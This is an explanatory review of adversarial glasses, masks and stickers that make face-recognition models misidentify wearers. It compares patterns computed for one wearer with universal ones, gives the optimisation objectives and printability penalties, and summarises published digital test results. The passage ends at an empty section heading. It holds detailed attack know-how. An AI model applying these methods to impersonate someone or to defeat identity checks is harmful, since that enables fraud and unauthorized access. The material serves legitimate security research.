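# Adversarial glasses and other facial accessories against face recognition: patterns made for one wearer and patterns made for many

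## Face recognition and the ways a worn pattern can defeat it

Adversarial accessories are glasses, masks, stickers and patches with a printed pattern that makes a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. A designer computes the pattern with the help of a recognition model, an idea that goes back to the eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016). For a personalised pattern, the designer uses photographs of the one person who will wear it. For a universal pattern, the designer uses photographs of many people, and the pattern is meant to work on wearers who were not among them. Each new wearer needs a new personalised pattern, while anyone could use a ready-made universal one. Whether either kind works depends first of all on the recognition system it is used against.

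### From camera image to similarity score

Most face recognition systems follow the same sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, lists three operations: detection, which establishes whether an image contains a face; feature extraction, which turns the face into numbers; and comparison, which matches those numbers against one or more known faces. Between detection and extraction, software aligns the face by rotating, cropping and resizing it so that the eyes and other landmarks are in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, cite an increase in the accuracy of one well-known model, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63% from alignment alone.

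A face recognition system discards most of the original picture. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) gives figures for a system built on ArcFace, a widely used recognition method. The detector finds five facial landmarks in a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values, and the system then produces an aligned face of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112) and finally reduces it to 512 numbers. A face image this small does not show individual hairs or skin pores, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). It presumably does not show fine printed detail on glasses either, so a worn pattern has to use patches of colour coarse enough to remain visible after the image is shrunk.

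The list of numbers at the end is the face embedding, also called a template or feature vector. A neural network computes it. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs until embeddings of one person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie apart. In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) describe the ideal as one in which the two least similar photographs of one person are still closer together than the two most similar photographs of different people. They add that this is hard to achieve because one person's face varies a lot between pictures and some people look alike.

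Comparison is simple by contrast. A common measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The operator sets a similarity threshold, and the system matches two faces as the same person when their score is above it. The score is not a probability, and developers report it on their own scales. The National Academies list ranges such as 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 0 to 19,000, with no standard to connect them. A threshold of 0.40 in one experiment therefore can't be compared with 0.40 in another.

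A low score is also ambiguous, because it can come from two different people or from a bad photograph of the same person. Anything that blurs, shades or covers a face may lower the score, even without a computed pattern, so a trial of a patterned accessory needs a comparison with a plain one of the same shape.

### Verification, search and the closed-set classifier

One-to-one verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks that its user is its owner. One-to-many search, or identification, is used to find out who someone is. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this task as comparing the new embedding with every embedding in a database, the gallery, and retrieving the most similar. Liu and colleagues treat search as verification repeated against each person in the gallery. This fairly describes most systems, though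 some search algorithms take shortcuts.

Operators can adjust the number of top matches that a search returns and the threshold that a match must exceed to be listed, according to the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025). A casino looking for a few barred gamblers among thousands of strangers wants a high threshold to avoid repeatedly stopping innocent customers. The National Academies report that criminal investigators usually set no threshold. Their systems return a ranked list of candidates whether or not the right person is in the gallery, and a human examiner reviews it.

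In its last step, a closed-set classifier instead assigns a probability to each person on a fixed list, the people it was trained on, and returns the most probable name. Sharif and colleagues tested their printed glasses on two such classifiers, one with a list of 10 people and one with 143. They first had to add themselves to the lists, because a closed-set classifier misidentifies every unlisted face even without the glasses. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, object to the closed-set assumption, arguing that only a fraction of the people who pass a real system are in its gallery, so it must be able to reject the rest.

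Classifiers and systems that compare embeddings are closely related. Sharif and colleagues built their small classifiers by copying 37 layers of a network trained on 2,622 celebrities and adding a new decision layer, using about 40 photographs per person. Developers also commonly train embedding networks as classifiers before using them to compare pairs, a mismatch that *SphereFace2* (2021) sets out to remove. But the two designs fail under different conditions. A wearer escapes a ten-person classifier as soon as any of the nine other names becomes more probable than her own. To escape a system that compares embeddings, she has to bring her own similarity score below a threshold, regardless of anyone else's score. Current systems compare embeddings, and *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in images, describes modern recognition in those terms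 throughout. High success rates in the early classifier experiments therefore don't by themselves show that the attacks would work as well on current systems.

### Dodging and impersonation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020), Szegedy and colleagues first produced such images in 2013 by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. Many definitions still require the alteration to be that faint. A worn pattern does not fit them because anyone can see it, though it is meant to pass for an ordinary, if loud, pair of glasses.

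A wearer may want to avoid being recognised as themselves, which is called dodging (Kilany and Mahfouz call it obfuscation). They may instead want to be recognised as a specific other person, which is called impersonation.

Suppose a system declares a match when a score exceeds 0.40, and a woman's bare face scores 0.70 against her enrolled photograph. To dodge recognition, she needs a pattern that lowers this score to 0.40 or below. It doesn't matter whom she resembles afterwards, if anyone. Now suppose her bare face scores 0.05 against a colleague's photograph. To impersonate that colleague, she needs a pattern that raises this score above 0.40. A pattern that only lowers her own score or makes her match a third person would fail.

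Dodging and impersonation require turning the embedding by similar minimum angles. A cosine similarity of 0.70 corresponds to about 46 degrees between two embeddings, 0.40 to about 66 and 0.05 to about 87, so either goal takes a turn of at least about 21 degrees. But the direction of the turn matters more for impersonation. An embedding of 512 numbers can move in a vast number of directions, and a movement unrelated to either photograph still lowers the woman's score against her own (to 0.40 at about 55 degrees) but never brings her nearer to the colleague. A crude disturbance can therefore be enough for dodging, while impersonation requires a turn towards the colleague's embedding. Sharif and colleagues likewise expected a model to be easier to push into an arbitrary mistake than into a chosen one.

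A higher threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. If the operator raises it to 0.60, the woman can dodge with a drop of 0.10, while impersonation takes a rise of more than 0.55. If the system has no threshold and lists the ten most similar people, a score of 0.35 may not be low enough to keep her off the list, because she still ranks first when nobody else in the gallery scores above 0.30.

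| System | Dodging succeeds when | Impersonation succeeds when |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one verification | the wearer's score against her own photograph does not exceed the threshold | her score against the chosen person's photograph exceeds it |
| Search with a threshold | none of her own photographs in the gallery scores above the threshold | the chosen person's photograph scores above the threshold and outranks the others |
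| Search without a threshold | her photographs drop off the candidate list, or the examiner passes over them | the chosen person appears on the list and the examiner accepts the match |
| Closed-set classifier | any other listed person becomes the most probable | the chosen person becomes the most probable |

An attacker's goal depends on where the system is used. At a phone lock, the threat is impersonation, since dodging only locks the wearer out of her own phone. Under a street camera that checks faces against a watchlist, the goal is usually dodging. Systems that guard something valuable often add presentation-attack detection, also called anti-spoofing, which checks that the face in front of the camera is live and undisguised. A pattern can fool the recognition network and still fail this check.

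An accessory can also interfere before the embedding stage. Sharif and colleagues computed patterns that kept a face detector from finding a face, so the system had nothing to compare. Infrared-blocking lenses act even earlier, by changing what the camera records.

### Why the change goes into an accessory

An attacker who walks past a camera can change only her own appearance, whereas one who edits a digital photograph can alter every pixel. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason why changes spread over the whole image are impractical in the physical world. Such changes are hard to print and hard for a camera to pick up, and some of them fall in the background, which the wearer cannot alter.

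Sharif and colleagues found that when they let the computer change the whole face, the alteration that fooled the model averaged 1.7 units of colour value per pixel. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would have hidden such a small alteration.

An accessory gets around this by concentrating the change in a small area. The eyeglass frames in the 2016 experiments covered about 6.5% of the aligned face image, but inside that area the colours could be as strong as the printer allowed. People also plausibly wear something on that part of the face. Sharif and colleagues emphasized this second advantage because a person in odd glasses, unlike one in heavy disguise paint, can always say that the machine made a mistake.

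According to Wei and colleagues, a printed pattern must work despite the printer's limited resolution and range of colours; changes in viewpoint, distance and light; and lens distortion, sensor noise and image compression. Nobody can adjust the pattern once it is on the wearer's face, and it may draw attention even when it works.

For this reason, the kind of experiment matters. In a digital test, researchers use software to add the accessory to a photograph. In a physical trial, a person wears the printed object in front of a camera. Both usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but an attempt may be an image, a video frame or a whole person. A pattern that hides its wearer in 90% of frames leaves the wearer recognisable in ten of every hundred, and any one of those could trigger an alert in a system that acts on a single match. In impersonation, counting by frame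 can instead understate the risk, because the attacker may need to succeed only once.

### What the designer knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the designer knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate how each change of colour will affect the output. This is realistic when developers publish their models. Commercial systems rarely offer such access, so attacks on them are usually black-box, meaning the designer can at most see the system's outputs.

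A black-box designer may submit many images to the model and learn from its responses, or compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. A pattern that works on a model it was not computed for is said to transfer. Vakhshiteh and colleagues expect patterns to transfer more easily between models with the same structure but different training data than between models with different structures. People who sell accessories or wear them in public depend almost entirely on transfer, because they seldom know which software processes a given camera's images.

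These attacks all target a model that is already trained. In a different kind of attack, some researchers use glasses as triggers for a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers in this field use "universal" for patterns that work across images, across people or across models, and these different uses cause a good deal of confusion.

The most modest kind of generality is success across different images of one wearer. A face looks different from one image to the next, so Sharif and colleagues computed each pattern from a set of photographs of the same person, looking for one design that worked on all of them. Every accessory meant for real use needs this property, but the pattern is still personalised, however many images of the wearer it works on.

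A stronger requirement is that a pattern work across wearers. A "universal pattern" here is one that a designer computes from many people's photographs and that should then work on people the designer has never seen. A weaker version is the pattern set, a small number of universal patterns chosen so that, for most wearers, at least one should work. Using a set takes more effort, because the wearer has to find out which pattern suits her face.

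The term "universal" sometimes covers success across models, which is also called transfer. The two ideas have been mixed since at least *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which showed that a single faint change could make a network misclassify most natural images, found that the same change often worked on other networks, and described such changes as "doubly universal". Vakhshiteh and colleagues later included good transferability in their definition of universality. Keeping the two separate is useful for accessories, because a pattern may work on nearly everyone who wears it but only against the model it was computed on, or it may fool several models but only on one person's face.

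Wang and colleagues expect perturbations that must work on diverse inputs to be harder to compute and to succeed less often than those made for a single input. They describe single-input perturbations as highly effective on that input but not reusable, so the designer has to start again for each new one.

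## How a pattern is computed for one wearer or for many

The computation is much the same for one wearer as for many, apart from the photographs it uses. The designer chooses an objective, a formula that measures how far a pattern is from having its intended effect, and a computer changes the pattern's colours in small steps to reduce that number.

### The objective for printed glasses

In 2016 Sharif and colleagues wrote the objective for closed-set classifiers. Let $p_c(x+r)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to person $c$ when photograph $x$ carries pattern $r$. Their classification loss is in essence

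$$\ell(x+r,c)=-\log p_c(x+r)$$

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to $c$ (0.16 at a probability of 0.85) and large when it assigns a low one (4.6 at 0.01). An impersonation attack searches for the pattern that minimizes the loss for the target, while a dodging attack searches for the pattern that maximizes the loss for the wearer.

The plus sign is shorthand, since printed frames hide the skin under them instead of mixing with it. Wang and colleagues write the step out with a mask $M$, which is 1 where the accessory sits and 0 elsewhere:

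$$x^{adv}=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot r$$

To find a pattern that works on more than one image of its wearer, Sharif and colleagues photographed each wearer 30 to 50 times, without the glasses and with slight changes of pose, and added up the loss over this set $X$. They also added two penalties for patterns that would not survive printing and photographing. The full objective for impersonating a target $t$ is

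$$\min_{r}\left(\sum_{x\in X}\ell(x+r,t)+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)\right)$$

For dodging, the loss has a minus sign and the wearer's identity replaces $t$. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the penalties. Sharif and colleagues used 0.15 and 0.25, which worked, though each run took too long for them to try many other values.

TV is the total variation, which compares each pixel with two of its neighbours:

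$$\mathrm{TV}(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Total variation is zero for frames of one solid colour and very high for frames covered in random speckles. Penalising it pushes the pattern towards smooth patches, which look more natural. A camera can also pick up smooth patches, whereas it is unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately.

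NPS is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour $q$ and a set $P$ of colours that the printer can produce, it is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(q)=\prod_{p\in P}|q-p|$$

If $q$ matches any printable colour, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. The score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. To find $P$, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and condensed the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so the researchers recorded the printed result for each requested colour and corrected the final print accordingly.

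The computer minimises the objective by gradient descent. It works back through the network to calculate whether slightly increasing each colour value in the frames would raise or lower the objective. It then changes all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the objective and repeats the process, up to 300 times in the 2016 experiments. The designer needs white-box access to the target model or a substitute to make this calculation. The search can miss the best pattern by stopping at one that any small change would make worse, even though a very different pattern would do better.

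Because real glasses never sit in exactly the same place twice, the software moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step before computing the loss.

### Replacing names with similarity scores

Current models return an embedding instead of a name, so the loss has to change. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, base their losses on the cosine similarity between the embedding of the disguised face, $f(x+r)$, and the embedding of a reference photograph, $f(x_a)$:

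$$L_{dodge}=\frac{1+\cos\big(f(x+r),f(x_a)\big)}{2}\qquad L_{imp}=\frac{1-\cos\big(f(x+r),f(x_a)\big)}{2}$$

The reference shows the wearer in the first formula and the target in the second. Both losses run from 0 to 1, and the computer minimises whichever applies. If a dodging pattern lowers the wearer's similarity from 0.70 to 0.40, the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.70.

With this form, the wearer need not be in the model's training data. One reference photograph is enough to compute a score, so a designer can use pictures of anyone, which is convenient for making a universal pattern.

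Neither loss contains a threshold. In *AdvHat* (2019), Komkov and Petiushko computed a paper sticker for the front of a hat by minimising the similarity itself plus a total-variation penalty. They gave no percentage of successful attacks because success depends on the threshold. For the ArcFace model they attacked, they put suitable thresholds between 0.328, if the operator accepts one false match in ten comparisons, and 0.823, if the operator accepts one in a thousand. A designer who doesn't know the threshold can only change the score as much as possible.

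### Averaging over physical conditions

Early adversarial images tended to lose their effect when someone rotated or shifted them, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The random shifts of the 2016 frames were a partial remedy. Athalye and colleagues made a general method of the idea in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and called it expectation over transformation. The designer specifies the range of conditions under which a camera might see the object, and the computer minimises the average loss over that range:

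$$\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{k\sim K}\big[L(x,r,k)\big]$$

Here $k$ is one random draw from the conditions $K$, such as a particular angle, distance and brightness. Nobody can compute the loss for every condition, so the computer averages it over a sample. Athalye and colleagues used the method to make solid objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints, by treating the view from a random angle as one more transformation.

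To compute a forehead sticker, Zheng and colleagues sampled photographs of the wearer with different expressions. They also sampled the sticker's bend and position and the whole face's rotation, size, brightness and contrast, and added a little noise. They trained a small network on a printed and photographed palette to predict how each digital colour would appear on camera. The search could then use realistic colours from the start, without a separate penalty for unprintable ones.

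They found that some conditions were much harder than others, and argued that treating them all equally can lead the search to a poor solution. They therefore favor the easy conditions early in the run. Each condition gets a weight of $1-L/\lambda$, limited to between 0 and 1, where $L$ is its current loss and $\lambda$ grows during the run. At $\lambda=0.8$, a condition with a loss of 0.2 has a weight of 0.75 and one with a loss of 0.6 has a weight of 0.25. When $\lambda$ reaches 1.6, the weights rise to 0.88 and 0.63, so the hard condition counts for much more.

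A designer can also measure conditions instead of simulating them. For *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had each wearer move their head while wearing 3D-printed frames marked with green dots. Software used the dots to lay the pattern over the frames at the correct angle in every photograph. The researchers also measured how lamplight of different strengths changed the printed colours, and built those changes into the computation.

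### Filling the set with many people

To compute a universal pattern, the designer keeps the objective and fills $X$ with photographs of many people. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, did this for a fabric face mask meant for dodging:

$$\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,k}\left[\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\frac{1+\cos\big(f_j(R_k(r,x)),\,e_j(x)\big)}{2}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(r)$$

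The function $R_k$ draws the mask onto the face in photograph $x$ under random conditions $k$, and $e_j(x)$ is the reference embedding of the person in the photograph. At each step, the computer picks a random batch of photographs of different people and adjusts the one mask to lower the average similarity between the masked faces and their reference embeddings. The set $X$ held 500 photographs, five each of 50 men and 50 women.

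The sum over $J$ averages over a set of recognition models, which is meant to help the mask transfer to models outside the set. Zolfi and colleagues also computed separate masks for individual people, as a benchmark for the shared mask.

To draw a mask realistically on 100 different faces, the software reconstructs the three-dimensional shape of each face from its photograph, fits the mask to that shape and turns the result back into a flat picture. Every stage is differentiable, so the computer can calculate how each mask pixel affects the final similarity score, as gradient descent requires.

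A low average may still hide an uneven result. The objective gives credit for pushing an already unrecognisable wearer's score down further, even if another wearer stays just above the threshold. *Universal adversarial perturbations*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses a criterion closer to what a wearer cares about, the share of cases in which the model gets it wrong. Their changes are faint and cover whole photographs of everyday objects and animals. They look for a single change $v$ that satisfies

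$$\lVert v\rVert_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\ne\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition limits the size of the change to $\xi$. In the second, $\hat k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives image $x$, $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which the change may fail.

Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If $v$ already fools the classifier on an image, the algorithm skips that image, whereas an average would still include it. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image across the boundary to another label, adds that change to $v$, and scales $v$ back if it has grown too large. The algorithm repeats these passes until $v$ fools the classifier on the required share of images.

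### Why one pattern can work on many faces

Suppose each wearer's own best pattern lowers her score by 0.50, and the best patterns of different wearers are all at right angles to each other. If scores respond in proportion to the pattern, the best shared pattern of the same strength for $n$ wearers lowers each score by only $0.50/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.25 for four people and 0.05 for a hundred. A universal pattern for a large group is therefore possible only if the directions that work for different people overlap.

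Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such an overlap in an object classifier. They first compared their universal change with random noise of the same size. The universal change fooled the model on 85% of images, and the noise fooled it on 10%. The two figures should have been similar if the images' vulnerable directions had been unrelated.

They then computed the smallest change that fooled the model for each of many images and collected the directions of these changes in a matrix. The matrix's singular values, which show how many independent directions it effectively contains, fell off much faster than those of a matrix of random directions, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the changes. As a check, they tested a random combination of the 100 leading directions, which fooled the model on nearly 38% of images they had not used to find those directions.

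Other methods also suggest that the weakness lies more in the network than in any particular set of images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes one method that derives universal changes from how a network's internal features respond to its input, using only a few images, and another that uses no images.

This evidence comes from object classifiers and from changes to the whole picture, so it doesn't establish that a glasses-sized area offers enough shared directions. There is direct evidence for face masks. The mask that Zolfi and colleagues computed from 100 people lowered other people's similarity scores by far more than 0.05 in digital tests, though covering the mouth and nose accounts for part of that drop.

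The masks made by Zolfi and colleagues also came to resemble the lower half of a man's face, even when every training photograph showed a woman. They suspect a bias in the models. The resemblance may also indicate that a shared pattern works by supplying false facial features that pull many wearers towards the same region of the embedding space. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a comparable effect in their classifiers, where universal changes sent most images to a few dominant labels.

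### A generator trained on real glasses

A smoothness penalty does not make adversarial glasses look like glasses sold in shops. By 2019, Sharif and colleagues had tried symmetric patterns, repetitive patterns and gradual colour changes, with limited or no success. They concluded that they couldn't express "inconspicuous" as a formula and would have to teach it by example.

They downloaded 26,520 pictures by searching for eyeglasses, kept the 8,340 that showed a pair on a white background, and transferred the colours and textures to one fixed frame shape. Doing this twice per picture gave 16,680 training designs. They first moved every colour into the range of their printer, so that the examples also reflected what could be printed.

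The method extends a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list $z$ of random numbers, 25 in this case, into a picture of glasses. The discriminator $D$ sees both real designs and generated ones and learns to give the real ones a higher score. The generator learns to produce glasses that the discriminator takes for real. Sharif and colleagues added a third network, the face classifier $F$, which stays unchanged throughout, and trained the generator to minimise

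$$\sum_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)-\kappa\sum_{z}L_F\big(x+G(z)\big)$$

The first sum is low when the glasses look real to the discriminator. In the second, $L_F$ is high when the glasses fool the classifier. For dodging, $L_F$ is the total probability of all the other people minus the wearer's probability, $p$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals $1-2p$.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. Each update to the generator combines two corrections, one to make the glasses more realistic and one to make them better at fooling the classifier. The software scales the corrections to equal length, then gives realism a quarter of the weight and fooling three quarters. Training stops once the classifier makes the desired mistake, or after one pass through the designs, because longer runs produced conspicuous glasses.

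The 2016 method produces a single pattern, while a trained generator produces a new one for each list of random numbers. To make glasses for one wearer, Sharif and colleagues trained the generator on 45 photographs of that person, used it to produce 48 designs, and printed the one that performed best in software.

For universal glasses, they put different people into $X$. With many people, the generator began to produce patterns that no longer resembled real glasses, so they divided the people into groups of similar faces and trained one generator for each group. They formed the groups with k-means++, a standard clustering method, using the distance between face embeddings. Each group had 10 people in the tests with 50 or 100 people. The idea is that similar faces may need similar patterns, which leaves the generator more freedom to make the glasses look ordinary.

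To get a small pattern set from these generators, the researchers produced 100 designs and looked for the one, two, five or ten that together worked for the most people. Finding the best combination is impractical, so they used an approximate method guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible result. The generators had not been trained on these wearers, but the researchers selected the designs using the same test images that they used to measure success, so the published success rates for the sets are probably somewhat too high.

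### Four wearers with one pattern or two

An invented example with small numbers shows what a shared pattern costs. Four wearers each have a similarity of 0.70 with their own enrolled photographs, and the threshold is 0.40. A pattern $r$ consists of just two numbers and has length 1, which stands for the limited area and colours of an accessory. (The 2016 frames had nearly 10,000 colour values.) The pattern changes wearer $i$'s score to

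$$s_i(r)=0.70-g_i\cdot r$$

The vector $g_i$ describes how her score responds to the two numbers, and her best personal pattern points in the same direction. The best shared pattern for the average score points in the direction of the sum of all four vectors, (0.55, 1.25), which is about (0.40, 0.92) when scaled to length 1.

| Wearer | $g_i$ | Score with her own pattern | Score with one shared pattern | Score with two shared patterns |
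|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Every wearer evades recognition by a wide margin with a personal pattern, but only wearers 2 and 3 do with the shared one. Wearers 1 and 4 respond to the first number in opposite ways, so a pattern that suits one is bad for the other.

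The objective also affects which pattern is chosen. The pattern (0, 1) gives scores of 0.70, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30, so three of the four wearers evade recognition, but a designer who minimises the average score would reject it because its average is higher (0.39 instead of 0.36). No pattern of length 1 works for all four, because wearer 1 needs a first number of at least 0.6, and wearer 4 would then need a second number of at least 1.2.

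Two patterns solve the problem if the designer groups the wearers well. One pattern for wearers 1 and 3 and another for wearers 2 and 4 bring everyone to about 0.23 or 0.24, nearly as low as with personal patterns. If the designer instead pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, wearers 1 and 4 end up at 0.48 and remain recognisable. This example groups wearers by their vectors $g_i$, while the 2019 algorithm groups them by their embeddings. Grouping by embeddings helps only to the extent that people with similar faces also respond to similar patterns.

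A fifth wearer, who was not included in the computation, has $g=(0.3,-0.2)$. The single shared pattern raises her score to 0.76, and the two group patterns give 0.50 and 0.98. She would be recognised wearing any of the three, and two of them make her easier to recognise than she is with a bare face. A pattern computed for her alone would lower her score to 0.34. To avoid such failures, the designer needs training photographs of people varied enough to include some who respond as she does.

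Real scores are not linear functions of the pattern, so the equivalent of $g_i$ changes as the pattern changes. The computer therefore has to recalculate it at every step.

### Photographs, computing time and prints

| | Personalised pattern | One universal pattern | Pattern set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 30 to 50 of each wearer in 2016 | 500 of 100 other people for the mask by Zolfi and colleagues | one each of up to 100 other people in the 2019 tests |
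| Access to a model | for every new wearer | once, for the designer | once for the designer, and again if the wearer wants to test which design suits her |
| Computing | one run per wearer | one run in total | one run per group of similar faces |
| Printing | a new design for each wearer | the same design for everyone | several designs, of which the wearer keeps one |

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues needed a separate pattern for each combination of wearer, goal and classifier. One step of gradient descent with about 30 photographs took 53 seconds on a laptop, so a full run of 300 steps took about 4.4 hours, and printing the pattern cost about 22 US cents. Three wearers, two goals and two classifiers required twelve patterns, or up to 53 hours of computing. Current hardware would make each run much faster, but the twelve patterns would still need twelve runs.

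The time for one step grows in proportion to the number of photographs. At the 2016 speed, 300 steps over all 500 photographs in the universal set would have taken about 73 hours, as long as 17 personalised runs. Even at that rate, the universal pattern saves computing time from about the seventeenth wearer onwards. Drawing small random batches, as Zolfi and colleagues did, makes each step much faster.

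Both approaches need a model to compute on, but a designer can compute a universal pattern without the wearer's involvement. She doesn't have to send the designer dozens of photographs of her face, which may matter if she wants the glasses for privacy. If the operator later switches to a model that the old patterns don't fool, the designer has to repeat the computation only once for a universal pattern, but once per customer for personalised ones.

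## Computer tests that compare the two approaches

Showing that a universal pattern works on strangers takes many wearers, and in practice only digital tests can supply hundreds of them.

### Ordinary glasses as a control

Glasses can cause face recognition mistakes even when they aren't designed to. In 2019, before trying any adversarial pattern, Sharif and colleagues measured this effect on four closed-set classifiers they had trained. They built two on the VGG network from their earlier work and two on OpenFace, a network small enough for phones. One classifier of each type recognised 10 people and the other 143. The researchers then added glasses to the face images, using a generator that had only learned to imitate real designs.

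At first, these harmless glasses made the larger VGG classifier misidentify the wearer 26.87% of the time. Sharif and colleagues suspected that some people had never worn glasses in its training photographs. They retrained it on extra copies of those photographs with generated glasses added, two per original, and did the same for the other classifiers (with up to 100 copies per original for OpenFace). The retrained classifiers gave these results:

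| Classifier | Correct on ordinary test photographs | Dodging with ordinary glasses | Impersonation with ordinary glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| VGG, 143 people | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 14% | 1% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 86% | 22% | under 1% |

The 22% error rate overstates the effect of the glasses, because the larger OpenFace classifier also got 14% of the ordinary photographs wrong. The smaller one made no mistakes on ordinary photographs, so its 14% error rate with glasses is due to the glasses. A dodging rate of 15% against either classifier would therefore be no evidence that a pattern works. Accidental impersonation was so rare that even a 5% impersonation rate would be evidence that a pattern works.

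### Patterns made for one wearer

In digital tests in 2016, Sharif and colleagues computed glasses for 10 or 20 people per classifier and attacked three photographs of each person. Every dodging attempt succeeded on all three classifiers. Impersonation always succeeded on the two smaller classifiers, and 91.67% of the time on the one trained to recognize 2,622 people. The researchers guessed that with so many identities, some lie between the attacker and the target, so the attack has to get past several wrong identities to reach the right one.

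Sharif and colleagues used stricter criteria in their 2019 tests. A dodging attempt succeeded only if the classifier identified the wearer as someone else and gave the wearer's true identity a probability below 0.01. Impersonation required a probability above 0.92 for the target. With glasses from the new generator, dodging still succeeded in every attempt against all four classifiers. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt against the two 10-person classifiers, and in 88% (VGG) and 90% (OpenFace) of attempts against the 143-person ones.

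The older method did about as well under the same rules, with success rates of 100% for dodging and 88% to 100% for impersonation, though it did not have to use printable colours. A third method, which could change each colour value by at most 12% of its range, had success rates of 37% to 85% for dodging and 3% to 13% for impersonation. The glasses evidently need strong colours to work, even in software.

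These personalised results are close to the maximum, but the task was easy. The designer had white-box access, and each pattern had to work on only one photograph of its wearer.

### Ten universal pairs for 143 people

For the universal glasses, Sharif and colleagues used only the two 143-person classifiers. They picked the two photographs of each person that both classifiers identified most confidently, which made dodging harder, and used one for training and the other for testing. They trained generators on randomly chosen groups of up to 100 people, using one generator per cluster of similar faces for the larger groups. They repeated every experiment five times with different people.

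The researchers selected sets of up to ten pairs of glasses from the 100 designs of each run. Ten pairs made by training on 100 people let 92% of the remaining people dodge the VGG classifier and 94% dodge the OpenFace one. Five pairs made by training on five people let more than half of the remaining people dodge recognition.

This is good evidence that universal patterns exist for glasses. The designs worked on people who weren't used to train the generator, and ordinary glasses had caused far fewer errors. Sharif and colleagues also put ordinary designs through the same procedure as a baseline, and found that success depended mainly on the number of people used in training and less on the number of pairs of glasses. Picking the best of many random designs therefore can't explain the whole effect.

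The 92% is the share of people for whom at least one of the ten pairs of universal glasses fools the classifier. Someone who picks a pair at random could succeed anywhere from 9.2% of the time, if exactly one pair works for each of those people, to 92% of the time, if all ten do.

To do better than a random pick, the wearer has to test the pairs on the model or a close copy of it. Someone hiding from an unknown camera network can't do this. A person who can test all ten on a copy of the right model could instead use that copy to compute a personalised pattern, though trying on ready-made glasses takes far less skill.

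Selecting the designs on the test photographs also made it easy for a set to score well by luck. Ten designs can be chosen from 100 in about 17 trillion ways. Training on 100 of the 143 people also left only 43 for testing, so 92% and 94% both correspond to about 40 people. Choosing the ten pairs on one group of people and scoring them on another would remove this bias.

The personalised and universal percentages also answer different questions:

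| | Personalised test of 2019 | Universal test of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 10 or 20 per classifier | the 43 left over after training on 100 |
| Photographs | three per person, each attacked separately | one per person, not used in training |
| Glasses | made for that person | any of ten shared pairs |
| Dodging succeeds when | the classifier names someone else and gives the true identity a probability below 0.01 | the classifier names someone else |

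The universal glasses had ten chances and an easier criterion, but they had to work on new faces, while the personalised glasses only had to work on a photograph the designer already had. The difference between 100% and 92% is therefore a poor measure of how much reliability a wearer loses by using a ready-made pattern.

### One pattern for five, ten or twenty people

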